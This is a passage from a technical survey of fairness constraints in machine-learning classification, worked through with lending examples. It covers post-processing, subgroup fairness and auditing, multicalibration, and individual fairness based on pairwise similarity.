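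The solution to this program covers only the people in the sample, but the solver also produces a multiplier for each fairness constraint, and these multipliers are enough to classify anyone. For a new applicant, LinearPost adds the resulting group adjustments to the estimated loss from each decision and picks the decision with the lower total, much as in the worked round. When the applicant's group is unknown, it averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its probability. Someone with an 80% chance of belonging to group a would face a cut-off of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53.

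The multipliers don't determine how often to approve people who are exactly at the cut-off. LinearPost breaks these ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the costs. Where random answers would seem unfair, Xian and Zhao suggest leaving out the noise and accepting approximate parity.

Errors in the estimated probability of repayment make the classifier less accurate but don't affect parity, provided the group estimates are right. Errors in the group estimates can break parity. They can also reduce accuracy, and the bound on that loss grows roughly as 1/α, so it is largest when the tolerance is tight. Parity still holds if the group estimates are right on average among people for whom the models make the same predictions.

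Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with the reduction and other methods in the harder setting where the classifier can't see the protected attribute. Methods that build fairness into training could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases they couldn't get disparities as low as post-processing could. The reduction also took the longest to run. Xian and Zhao ran it for only 50 rounds, the default in the library they used. The theory allows for far more, so stopping early may explain some of the remaining disparity, a possibility they also mention.

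I expect the choice between post-processing and retraining to depend mostly on the model. Post-processing takes little computation, and it is close to optimal when a large model already estimates probabilities well. If the bank must use a simple family of classifiers, such as short decision trees, the best fair tree may differ a lot from an adjusted version of the most accurate one, and the bank would then have to retrain to find it.

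### Decisions with many possible answers

The original reduction only handles yes-or-no decisions. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend it to any number of classes. Their version of demographic parity requires every class, not just a favourable one, to be predicted at the same rate in each group. With two groups, this takes four constraints per class. Their method can also impose demographic parity and equalised odds together, with a tolerance.

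The convergence proof allows for a learner that doesn't find the best classifier in each round, which matters in practice because most learners only approximately minimise classification error. If the learner's loss is always within τ of the minimum, the final gap increases by at most τ.

In tests on seven datasets with three or more classes, the method reduced disparities on every dataset relative to plain logistic regression, usually with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell most on the two datasets with the most classes, which cover crime rates and obesity. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that the number of classes is the cause. Part of the reason may be that their method gives the learner only one label and one weight per example. With two possible decisions, the label and weight show which is better and by how much, which is all the information the learner needs. With five, they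 show which decision is best and how much it matters, but the learner treats the other four as equally bad.

On three binary classification datasets, imposing both demographic parity and equalised odds reduced all three measures of disparity. This generally did slightly worse on each criterion than imposing that criterion alone, but imposing only demographic parity made the equalised odds measures worse on Adult. One of the three measures, however, was the weaker version of equalised odds that averages the two signed gaps.

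Post-processing has made similar progress. Chzhen and colleagues handle many classes by smoothing the choice between decisions. Instead of always picking the cheapest one, their classifier picks decision d with probability proportional to

exp(−β · cost(d)),

where cost(d) includes the multipliers' charges and β controls how strongly the classifier favours cheap decisions. Smoothing makes the search for multipliers a well-behaved convex problem, and the algorithm solves it by going through a stream of unlabelled examples, one at a time. After T examples, the expected violation is of order 1/√T, plus any error in the estimated constraints.

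The smoothing makes the classifier's decisions noticeably random in very few cases, all of them close to the cut-off. The analysis sets β to T/(8 log₂ T), which is about 750 for 100,000 examples. If the loss from approving a loan is 0.01 lower than the loss from refusing it, the applicant gets the loan with a probability of about 99.95%. At a difference of 0.001, the probability is only 68%.

### Training with privacy

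A bank may also have to protect the privacy of the people in its training data. The standard guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much the output of training can depend on any one person. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Private training usually works by limiting each person's influence on every update to the model and then adding noise. Fairness constraints make this harder because a group's approval rate depends on all its members. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a noisy table of counts. At each step, the algorithm adds up the model's predictions for each group and class in a small batch of data, then adds random noise to each total. It uses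 the noisy totals both to update the multipliers and to calculate how each person affects the constraints. Because the totals are already private, using them twice causes no further privacy loss.

This version of the game adjusts one model in small steps instead of training a new classifier in each round. Each step changes the model's parameters to lower the loss plus the weighted constraint violations, and changes the multipliers to raise that sum. The method works for neural networks and returns a single model instead of a mixture. However, it has a weaker guarantee: it reaches a point where small changes to the parameters would barely help, but a much better model might exist.

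At ε = 1, a neural network trained on face photographs reached 90% accuracy with a gap of 10 points between groups, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy. The method also handled demographic parity across 18 groups at once. But limiting each person's influence can make the constraints harder to meet. When Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero on the Adult dataset, the model could not achieve it if the limit on influence was too strict, even with no noise.

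### The trouble with one constraint per person

If the same method gave each person in the training data their own constraint, the number of rounds would not be an obstacle, since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, K. Going from four constraints to a million raises ln(K + 1) from 1.6 to 13.8, so the limit on rounds becomes less than nine times as large.

Yaghini and colleagues write that individual fairness constraints "cannot be formulated as rate constraints". This seems too strong as a claim about form. Their own framework allows a group to consist of a single example, and the chance that Q refuses a particular applicant is a weighted sum over classifiers, like any other rate. The bank can write the constraint down and the algorithm can enforce it on the training data, but the bank won't learn much about people outside that data.

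Agarwal and colleagues bound the sampling error, which is the difference between a rate in the training data and the true rate, for all classifiers in the family at once. For a single rate at 95% confidence, the bound is about 3.36/√nⱼ plus a term for the family's complexity.

| People the rate covers | Bound on the sampling error |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 3.4 points |
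| 100 | 34 points |
| 1 | 336 points |

A rate can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, so the last row gives no guarantee. Post-processing has the same problem, because Xian and Zhao's bound on the violation is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. Privacy makes the problem worse, because the noise that hides one person's contribution to a total also hides the total when it covers only that person.

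A bound that fails doesn't prove that estimation is impossible, but an example shows what goes wrong here. Suppose the bank requires that each person who would repay have at most a 5% chance of refusal. It can check this exactly for the people in its training data, and a flexible enough family of classifiers can satisfy every one of these constraints by memorising who repaid. The next applicant isn't in the data, so no constraint covers her, and memorising other people's labels doesn't help her. A constraint on a large group carries over to new members because the members in the data are a fair sample of the rest, but there is no such sample for a constraint on one person.

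Having only one label per person is a problem even for people in the data. If an applicant repaid, his chance of repaying may have been 99% or 55%, and the bank can't tell which from one outcome. His risk of a wrong decision, averaged over the possible outcomes, depends on that chance. To estimate it, the bank would need to see him face many such decisions, or make assumptions that let it learn about him from other people.

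## Constraints on every subgroup

A group criterion gets stricter as it covers more groups. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns and colleagues apply demographic parity and equal false positive rates to a very large collection of subgroups at once, an approach known as subgroup fairness. They define the subgroups with a class G of rules, each of which picks out a subgroup based on people's protected attributes, and require approximate equality for every subgroup defined this way.

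One natural class of subgroups consists of combinations of attributes, such as "women over 60 born abroad". With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations that specify every attribute. Another class is defined by linear threshold rules, which take a weighted sum of a person's attributes and include everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. There are infinitely many such rules, but on a finite dataset they produce only finitely many different subgroups.

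### The size weighting

The constraint multiplies each subgroup's deviation by its size:

share(g) × |rate(g) − rate(all)| ≤ γ for every subgroup g in G.

For demographic parity, the rates are approval rates and share(g) is the subgroup's share of the population. For false positives, share(g) is the share of the population that belongs to g and has a negative true label. Here is what a limit of γ = 0.01 allows under demographic parity.

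| Subgroup's share | Largest deviation allowed | In a population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 100 of 5,000 members |
| 10% | 10 points | 100 of 1,000 members |
| 2% | 50 points | 100 of 200 members |
| 1% or less | Any | All members, at most 100 |

A bank that approves half of all applicants can refuse every member of a 2% subgroup and still satisfy the constraint. As the last column shows, the constraint limits the share of decisions across the whole population that violate individual fairness, and 100 such decisions are enough to cover every member of a small subgroup.

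The reason for the weighting is statistical. Multiplying by the share turns the deviation into an average over everyone in the data, with non-members counting as zero, so its sampling error depends on the size of the whole dataset. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with n examples, the error for all subgroups and all classifiers at once is of order

√((dim(H) + dim(G)) / n),

up to logarithmic factors, where H is the family of classifiers and dim is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is. For linear threshold rules on d attributes it is d + 1.

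However, weighting deviations by group size gives small minorities little protection. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) gives an example in which a majority group gets the positive decision 80% of the time and a minority 10%. If the minority's share of the population is p, its weighted deviation is 0.7 × p × (1 − p), which is 0.175 when the groups are equally large but only 0.007 when the minority is 1% of the population. The paper's alternative, differential fairness, limits the ratio between any two groups' rates, which is 8 in this example regardless of the minority's size.

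*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that the weighting violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard of fairness shouldn't be lower for disadvantaged groups. It also argues that the weighting discourages data collection. If a model's accuracy for some group is 70 points below average and the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is within a limit of 0.01. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and the same model exceeds the limit. I find the first objection stronger than the second, since an auditor could take the group's share from a census instead of the dataset.

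But dropping the weights doesn't make small subgroups easier to measure. As a compromise, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a deviation that chance can't explain. A subgroup's score is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval for its deviation, or zero if the interval includes zero. In a dataset of 2,000 people, a 2% subgroup has 40 members and a 95% interval of roughly ±15 points, so a 50-point deviation would still count as about 35. An auditor who checks many subgroups needs wider intervals, because some subgroups will show large gaps by chance. This approach also lets small gaps in small subgroups pass, but here a subgroup is small if it has few members in the data, whatever its share of the population.

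### Finding the worst subgroup

Auditing a classifier for four groups only requires computing four rates, but auditing it for 262,000 subgroups or an infinite class requires a search method. Kearns and colleagues show that this search is a learning problem, in which the classifier's decisions are the labels and the goal is to find a rule in G that predicts them from protected attributes alone.

Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 applicants, including 15 of the 20 people in a subgroup. The subgroup's approval rate is 75%, so its weighted deviation is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. A guess that the bank approves everyone in the subgroup and refuses everyone else is right for the 15 approved members and the 45 refused non-members, or 60% of applicants. In general, when the overall approval rate is 50%, this guess has accuracy 1/2 + 2γ for a subgroup favoured by a weighted deviation of γ. The opposite guess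 is equally accurate for a disfavoured subgroup, so membership in the subgroup with the largest weighted deviation in either direction predicts the decisions best.

Agnostic learning means finding the best-fitting rule in a class without assuming that any rule fits well. The weak version only requires a rule that beats a coin toss by some margin, provided the class contains one that beats it by a larger margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent, meaning that an efficient algorithm for either gives one for the other. As a result, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit for combinations of attributes or for linear threshold rules. The obstacle is computing time rather than data, since about d/ε² examples are enough to estimate the weighted deviations of all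 2ᵈ combinations to within ε.

Auditing may be easier on real data than in the worst case. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, study attributes that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If every threshold rule has its cut-off at zero, so that each subgroup contains half the population, a polynomial-time algorithm can audit to any fixed precision. If the cut-offs can vary, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a useful guarantee, assuming that recovering a secret from noisy equations, a well-known problem in cryptography, is hard.

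Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that even in the easier case, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the largest violation, for any c > 0, under the same assumption. The result describes what happens as the number of attributes d grows. At d = 100 and small c, the margin is above 0.4, while a weighted deviation can never exceed 0.25, so the theorem doesn't rule out accurate audits at that scale.

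In practice, auditors use heuristics. Kearns and colleagues search with ordinary linear regression, which is fast but, as Hsu and colleagues point out, isn't guaranteed to find an unfairly treated subgroup when one exists. Anyone can confirm a subgroup it does find by counting. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a general-purpose optimisation solver instead. Hsu and colleagues caution that such solvers also can't certify a classifier as fair, because rounding errors and search shortcuts can make them miss a solution that exists.

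### Training against an auditor

The training method is the game from the previous section, with one multiplier for each direction of each subgroup's constraint. There are too many multipliers to update one by one, so in each round the second player, here called the Auditor, searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, then sets the multiplier for that violation to C and all others to zero. This search also requires a cost-sensitive learner, so the method needs one learner to train classifiers and another to find subgroups.

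Weighting by size also changes the penalties. In the two-group case, the extra penalty for approving a member of group g included the multiplier divided by share(g), which becomes very large for a tiny group. Multiplying the constraint by the share cancels the division, so no small subgroup can dominate the training. If the classifier gives too many false positives to subgroup g, the penalty for a false positive rises by λ × (1 − s) for members and falls by λ × s for non-members, where s is the subgroup's share of the people with negative labels.

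Kearns and colleagues offer two versions. In the first, the Learner adds random noise to the costs before choosing each classifier, and the result provably gets within ν of the best solution in

4√n · ln(2/δ) / ν⁴ rounds,

where δ is the chance of failure. With 2,000 examples and ν = δ = 0.05, this is over 100 million rounds, each of which trains many classifiers. The second version, fictitious play, is the one they actually ran. Each player responds to the average of the other's past choices, which takes only one call to a learner per player per round, but the proof of convergence holds only in the limit.

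### Experiments

The first test used the Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,994 US communities. The classifier uses 122 features to predict whether a community is in the top 30% for violent crime, and a false positive is a safer community that it labels as violent. The subgroups are all those that a linear threshold rule can define using 18 attributes, most of them about race. As Kearns and colleagues tightened the limit, the largest weighted deviation that the Auditor could find fell from 0.025 to zero, and the error rose from about 12% to 21%. Always predicting "not violent" has an error of 30%, so full subgroup fairness removed half of the classifier's advantage over a constant answer. Intermediate limits raised the error much less.

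A longer study by the same team, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tested whether equalising false positive rates between ordinary groups, one attribute at a time, is enough to protect the subgroups too. It compared the subgroup method with a version of the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues that equalised rates only between the ordinary groups. Both methods trained linear classifiers.

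| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Subgroup fairness from ordinary group constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18, on race | Much worse than the subgroup method |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4, including race and income | Nearly as good |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 (age, race, gender) | Considerably worse |
| Student | 396 | 5, including age and gender | Worse, with no clear pattern |

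On three of the four datasets, ordinary constraints left subgroup violations that the other method could remove. Law School was the exception, and its small number of protected attributes does not by itself explain why, because Adult has even fewer.

The loss of accuracy varied. On Communities and Crime, reducing the largest weighted deviation from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup containing 10% of the population, that reduction means the gap shrinks from 26 points to less than 5. On Student, the subgroup method removed all the unfairness it could detect and raised the error by about 2 points, while the ordinary constraints raised it by over 3 points and never got the deviation below 0.002. In a dataset of 396 students, however, a weighted deviation of 0.002 amounts to less than one false positive.

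Since the Auditor was a heuristic, Kearns and colleagues checked it by brute force on a smaller problem, with two protected attributes (the percentages of white and black residents) and a grid of 400 subgroups. For the unconstrained classifier, 61% of these subgroups had a weighted deviation above 0.02. The classifier most often mislabelled safer communities as violent when they had many white and few black residents. After seven rounds the bias had reversed, and after about 1,300 the largest deviation on the grid was below 0.0028. This is good evidence that the heuristic works with two attributes, but nobody can run the same check with 18 attributes.

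The results are uncertain in two other respects. First, the method converged within thousands of rounds on Communities and Crime and Law School, but on Adult it was still oscillating after 180,000. The proof guarantees little here, because the experiments set C to 10, which makes the allowed violation of each constraint at least 1/10, about four times the classifier's initial unfairness. Second, both papers report results only on the training data, so they don't show how well the classifiers generalise. For Communities and Crime, the bound on sampling error is of order √((123 + 19)/1,994), or about 0.27, before any constants, though generalisation is often far better than such bounds suggest.

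### Accurate and calibrated predictions for every subgroup

Two related ideas require predictions to be accurate for every subgroup rather than equal across subgroups. They apply to a predictor f that gives each person a probability, such as the chance of repaying a loan.

Multiaccuracy requires that the predictions not be too high or too low on average in any subgroup. In Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), *Multiaccuracy*, the condition is

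average of c(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α for every test c in a class,

where y(x) is the true label. A test can be a subgroup's membership rule, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, or the negative of one. The average runs over the whole population, so the size weighting is back: at α = 0.01, the average prediction for a 2% subgroup can be off by 50 points.

To achieve multiaccuracy, Kim and colleagues repeatedly train a simple model to predict where f goes wrong, and correct f accordingly. They tried this on a neural network that classifies faces as male or female, using 855 photographs balanced by gender and skin colour. The correction algorithm had no access to either attribute.

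| Error on 415 test photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The test set had only about 89 dark-skinned women, and errors on them fell from about 35 to 11. Errors on men rose by about three in total. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" bound for subgroups that the correction step checks, but it is loose, allowing a subgroup's error to triple and then rise a little more. Retraining the last layers of the network on the same photographs worked better (6.8% error for dark-skinned women), but it requires access to the network's internals.

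Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) define in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, is stricter. Within every subgroup in the class, about a share v of the people who receive any given prediction v must have the outcome. If a lender gives some members of a subgroup a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them must repay. This stops the lender from giving everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average score, as long as some rule in the class can pick out the creditworthy residents. The definition leaves out subgroups below a minimum size instead of weighting subgroups by size.

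The algorithm looks for a subgroup and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction, shifts those predictions towards the truth, and repeats. Large corrections make the predictions more accurate, so there is almost no trade-off with accuracy, and the squared error ends up at most 6α above that of the best predictor in any chosen comparison class. The search step is again equivalent to weak agnostic learning, with the same worst-case hardness.

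Subgroup fairness reduces accuracy because it equalises rates that may differ even when the risks are known perfectly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Good predictions will produce more false positives in that group, and lowering its risk scores to equalise the rates would hurt the people the test is for. But multicalibration doesn't help someone who objects that innocent members of their group suffer more errors. It also takes the data as given, so it can't correct for past discrimination that affected the outcomes.

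*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with an average calibration error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples when the number of subgroups grows as a power of 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 examples instead of 400, ignoring constants and logarithms. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating the multicalibration error of an existing predictor can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated one, so a regulator checking a bank's model could face a harder computational problem than the bank did in building it.

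Developers also may not need a special algorithm. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports experiments in which ordinary training sometimes gave a low multicalibration error, though post-processing generally reduced it further. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes benchmark tasks on which simple calibration methods gave better multicalibration than setting aside part of the training data for a separate correction step.

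### Why subgroups can't shrink to one person

Finer subgroups give stronger guarantees, but they become too small for reliable statistics long before each one is a single person. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that subgroup fairness gives no clear point at which to stop dividing. In its example, 6 religions, 7 races, 20 countries of origin and 3 sexual orientations already make 2,520 combinations.

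With the size weighting, one person in a population of 10,000 has a share of 0.0001, so the classifier's treatment of her can violate the constraint only if γ is smaller than that. But measuring weighted deviations to within 0.0001 takes on the order of 1/0.0001² = 100 million examples, which is 10,000 times the population.

Without the weighting, the constraint does bind, but the only average left is over a randomised classifier's draws, which gives the condition of Joseph and colleagues again.

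The class also can't include every possible set of people, since only a perfect classifier would pass. The other two definitions have the same limit. Kim and colleagues note that multiaccuracy for all possible tests would mean learning every label exactly, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that protecting every subpopulation would essentially require perfect predictions. Neither is possible with a small sample. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) works within this limit by constraining only "active" subgroups, because fairness measured on the others doesn't carry over to the population.

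Even an ambitious subgroup guarantee is far from a guarantee for each individual. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a million people into 1,024 combinations of about 977 people each, if they are spread evenly. Keeping every combination within 10 points of the overall rate requires a γ of about 0.0001, which in turn requires on the order of a billion examples. The guarantee would still apply only to the average over those 977 people and wouldn't limit how the errors are distributed among them. Belonging to many protected subgroups doesn't help a person much either, since the average in every one of them can be acceptable even if she is misclassified.

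## Constraints on pairs of similar people

An applicant whom the bank refuses may not care about any subgroup's average. Her complaint may be that the bank approved someone just like her. Dwork and colleagues turn this complaint into a constraint on every pair of people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y.

Here M(x) is the probability distribution over outcomes that the classifier gives to person x, D measures how far apart two such distributions are, and d is the similarity metric. For a yes-or-no decision, where p(x) is the chance that the bank approves x, the usual version is

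|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. At distance 0 their chances must be equal, and at distance 1 the constraint has no effect. Mathematicians call this constraint a Lipschitz condition because it limits how fast a function's output can change with its input.

A classifier that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition. The metric also doesn't determine who should get the better outcome. One advertiser may want customers with good credit and another may want customers with poor credit, and both can respect the same metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore let a regulator or a civil rights organisation propose the metric, which is public, and let the company choose the losses it wants to minimise. The guarantee also holds after later processing: if a classifier sorts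 people into categories and a second system uses only the category, the final outcomes of two people still differ by no more than the distance between them.

### The linear program

In the linear programs for group criteria, the unknowns were the weights of whole classifiers. Dwork and colleagues use a separate unknown μₓ(a) for the probability that person x gets outcome a. If L(x, a) is the loss from giving x that outcome, the task is to

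minimise the average over all people x of Σ μₓ(a) · L(x, a), summed over outcomes a,

subject to D(μₓ, μᵧ) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each person's probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1. This is a linear program as long as linear inequalities can express D, and they can for both of the measures in the paper.

The first measure is total variation, which is half the sum of |μₓ(a) − μᵧ(a)| over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision it equals |p(x) − p(y)|, so each pair needs two rows:

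p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) and p(y) − p(x) ≤ d(x, y).

With more than two outcomes, the program can add an unknown for each outcome and pair of people, at least as large as the difference, in either direction, between their probabilities of that outcome. For each pair, half the sum of these unknowns must be at most d(x, y).

The second measure, D∞, compares ratios. It is the largest value of |ln(μₓ(a)/μᵧ(a))| over all outcomes, and the constraint becomes

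μₓ(a) ≤ e^d(x, y) · μᵧ(a) for every outcome a, and the same with x and y swapped.

The distance d(x, y) is a fixed number, so e^(d(x, y)) is a coefficient and the inequality is linear. The definition of differential privacy has the same form, with databases in place of people.

The two measures differ most when an outcome is rare. This is what each measure allows for x when the distance between x and y is 0.1.

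| Chance that y gets a loan | x's chance under total variation | x's chance under D∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 45.2% to 54.8% |
| 2% | 0% to 12% | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% |

D∞ is stricter at any given distance, so a classifier that satisfies it also satisfies the total variation version. Dwork and colleagues suggest that D∞ may still be the better choice, because distances can then be larger than 1 and don't have to be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. One drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that if one person has no chance of a loan, nobody at a finite distance from her can have any chance either.

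With total variation and 10,000 applicants, the program has about 100 million constraints for the pairs alone. A bank that has to use a particular family of classifiers can apply the same constraints to a mixture Q of classifiers from that family, replacing p(x) with Σ Q(h) · h(x).

### Three applicants

Suppose a bank wants to accept x and reject y and z, and each wrong decision adds 1 to its loss. Under the metric, the distance is 0.2 between x and y, 0.2 between y and z, and 0.4 between x and z. Under total variation, the bank's options include these.

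| Rule | p(x) | p(y) | p(z) | Total expected loss | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank wants | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Accept everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Graded chances | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A chance for x only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |

Without randomising, the bank must treat all three alike. Accepting one person and rejecting another is a difference of 1, which is more than any of the distances, so a deterministic rule has a loss of at least 1. Randomising reduces this to 0.8. No rule can do better, because the total loss is

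1 − p(x) + p(y) + p(z) = 1 − (p(x) − p(y)) + p(z),

and p(x) − p(y) is at most 0.2 while p(z) is at least 0.

The last two rules in the table have the same loss, and so does every rule in between. Moving from the last rule to the graded one raises x's chance from 20% to 40%, and it raises the chance of wrongly accepting y by the same amount. The bank has no reason to prefer any of these rules, but the choice matters to x. The linear program doesn't determine which rule to use unless someone changes the losses.

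Randomising doesn't help under D∞ with the same distances. p(z) must be at least e^−0.4 · p(x), or about 67% of p(x), and p(y) must be at least 82% of p(x). Each percentage point of approval chance for x therefore requires a total of about 1.5 points for y and z, whom the bank wants to reject, so the best rule is to reject everyone.

### Letting a small share of pairs fail

The linear program covers only a fixed set of people. As with a separate constraint for each person, meeting it on the training data guarantees little for new applicants, so Rothblum and Yona ask for less. Their approximate metric fairness requires that, for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population,

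P[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α,

where h(x) is the chance that x gets the positive decision. The tolerance γ is the extra difference in treatment that doesn't count as a violation, and α is the share of pairs that may be violations. With γ = 0.05, two identical applicants may have chances of 50% and 55%.

α is a share of all pairs, not just of similar ones, so a sensible α has to be well below the share of pairs whose distance is small. Suppose each of 10,000 applicants has 50 close counterparts and is at distance 1 from everyone else. Then only 0.5% of pairs can be violations, and α = 1% would place no limit on how differently a classifier treats similar people.

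### What α means for one person

The definition limits the share of violating pairs to α, which also limits the share of people who can be in many such pairs. Suppose a share b of the population each form violating pairs with more than a share s of everyone else. If we draw two people at random, the first belongs to this group with probability b, and if so, the second forms a violating pair with the first with probability greater than s. More than b × s of all pairs are therefore violations. Since that share can't exceed α, b must be less than α/s.

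If 1% of pairs fail, this gives the following limits.

| Wronged relative to more than | Share of people this can happen to |
|---|---|
| 1% of others | No limit |
| 2% of others | At most 50% |
| 10% of others | At most 10% |
| 50% of others | At most 2% |

At most 10% of people can have violations with more than 10% of others. A violation counts against both members of a pair, so if the bank approves one of two identical applicants and refuses the other, it counts against the approved applicant too.

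The condition guarantees nothing for a single applicant, but it gives some protection to every large group, even one that nobody listed in advance. For example, a group that makes up 15% of the population can't consist entirely of people who are wronged relative to more than 10% of others. Subgroup fairness, by contrast, protects the average rates of subgroups, but only those that its class of rules can define.

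### From the training data to new people

A bank could estimate the share of violating pairs by checking every pair in its data. With 10,000 people there are about 50 million pairs, but they are far from independent, since each person appears in 9,999 of them. One applicant with unusual features could affect thousands of pairs. Rothblum and Yona avoid this dependence by splitting the data into disjoint pairs, so that each person appears only once. This gives 5,000 independent pairs, to which standard statistics apply. Using all the pairs would also work, but their proof doesn't show that it converges faster.

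Their theorem covers all the classifiers in a family at once. With probability 1 − δ, every classifier that meets the condition on the sample with α and γ also meets it on the population with α + ε₁ and γ + ε₂, provided the number of examples is of order

r² · ln(1/δ) / (ε₁² · ε₂²),

where r measures how rich the family is. The γ term appears because a pair switches abruptly from fair to violating as the difference in treatment grows. The proof replaces this jump with a steep ramp, and a steeper ramp takes more data.

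With its constants included, the theorem requires about 330 million examples for linear predictors, allowing 5 percentage points of slack in α and 0.1 in γ at 95% confidence. Checking a single, already trained classifier takes much less data. If 1% of pairs are violations, 5,000 disjoint pairs are enough to estimate that share to within about 0.3 percentage points.

### Why the perfect version is hard

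Allowing no violations can also make learning computationally infeasible. Rothblum and Yona prove this with a task that is trivial without the fairness requirement, because the sign of one feature gives everyone's true label. They consider two kinds of metric. The first puts everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, so any classifier is fair. The second puts each person at distance 0 from a hidden counterpart with the opposite label, so a perfectly fair classifier must treat the two identically and has an error of exactly 50%.

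A pseudorandom generator, a cryptographic tool, hides the counterparts so that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of metric, even with a full description of the metric. An efficient learner that avoids any risk of a violation must therefore output a useless classifier in both cases, even though a perfect one is allowed in the first. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is the minimal assumption behind most of cryptography. The relaxed condition avoids the problem because two random people are almost never hidden counterparts, so a tiny α is enough to allow for them.

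These metrics are contrived, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge, and perfect fairness is easy to achieve for some natural metrics. Suppose the distance between two people is c times the ordinary distance between their feature vectors, and the chance of approval is (1 + w · x)/2 for a list of weights w. Two people's chances then differ by at most half the length of w times the ordinary distance between their feature vectors. Keeping the length of w below 2c therefore guarantees the original condition for every possible pair, including people who aren't in the data. The hardness result rules out a method that works for every metric, but a bank only needs a method that works for the metric it uses.

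### Efficient algorithms for the relaxed version

Even on the training data, requiring that at most 1% of pairs be violations is awkward. The set of classifiers that meet this requirement isn't convex: two classifiers can each break the limit for a different 1% of pairs, and a classifier halfway between them might break it for all of those pairs. Rothblum and Yona instead limit the average excess,

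average of max(0, |h(x) − h(x′)| − d(x, x′)) ≤ τ,

which is a convex constraint for linear predictors. If the average excess is at most τ, then at most τ/γ of the pairs can have an excess above γ. Setting τ = α · γ therefore guarantees the condition they want. For α = 1% and γ = 0.1, the average excess must be at most 0.001.

The algorithm may sacrifice accuracy, since it is only guaranteed to match the best classifier that satisfies a much tighter condition, with parameters α′ and γ′ that add up to α · γ. In the example, the comparison might be with classifiers that have α′ = 0.05% and γ′ = 0.0005. The best of these is at least as accurate as the best perfectly fair classifier in the family, but the bank's original limits may have allowed a much more accurate one.

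Linear predictors also change slowly from one person to the next, so they can't assign a probability near 0 just below a cut-off score and near 1 just above it. Logistic predictors can, because they pass the score through an S-shaped curve. Their fairness constraints aren't convex, so Rothblum and Yona move the problem into a much larger space where linear predictors can approximate the curve. The running time is polynomial if the curve's steepness is fixed, but exponential in the steepness. With a steepness of 3 and all errors at about 0.1, the formula in the proof requires more than 10⁵⁸ examples, so the result mainly shows that the task is feasible in principle.

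### Applicants who respond to the threshold

Most lenders use a cut-off rather than a predictor whose output changes gradually. A fixed cut-off breaks the Lipschitz condition because two people on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily similar. Zuo and Khalili (2025), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study what happens when applicants can also change their features to get a better decision, for example by paying down debt to raise a credit score.

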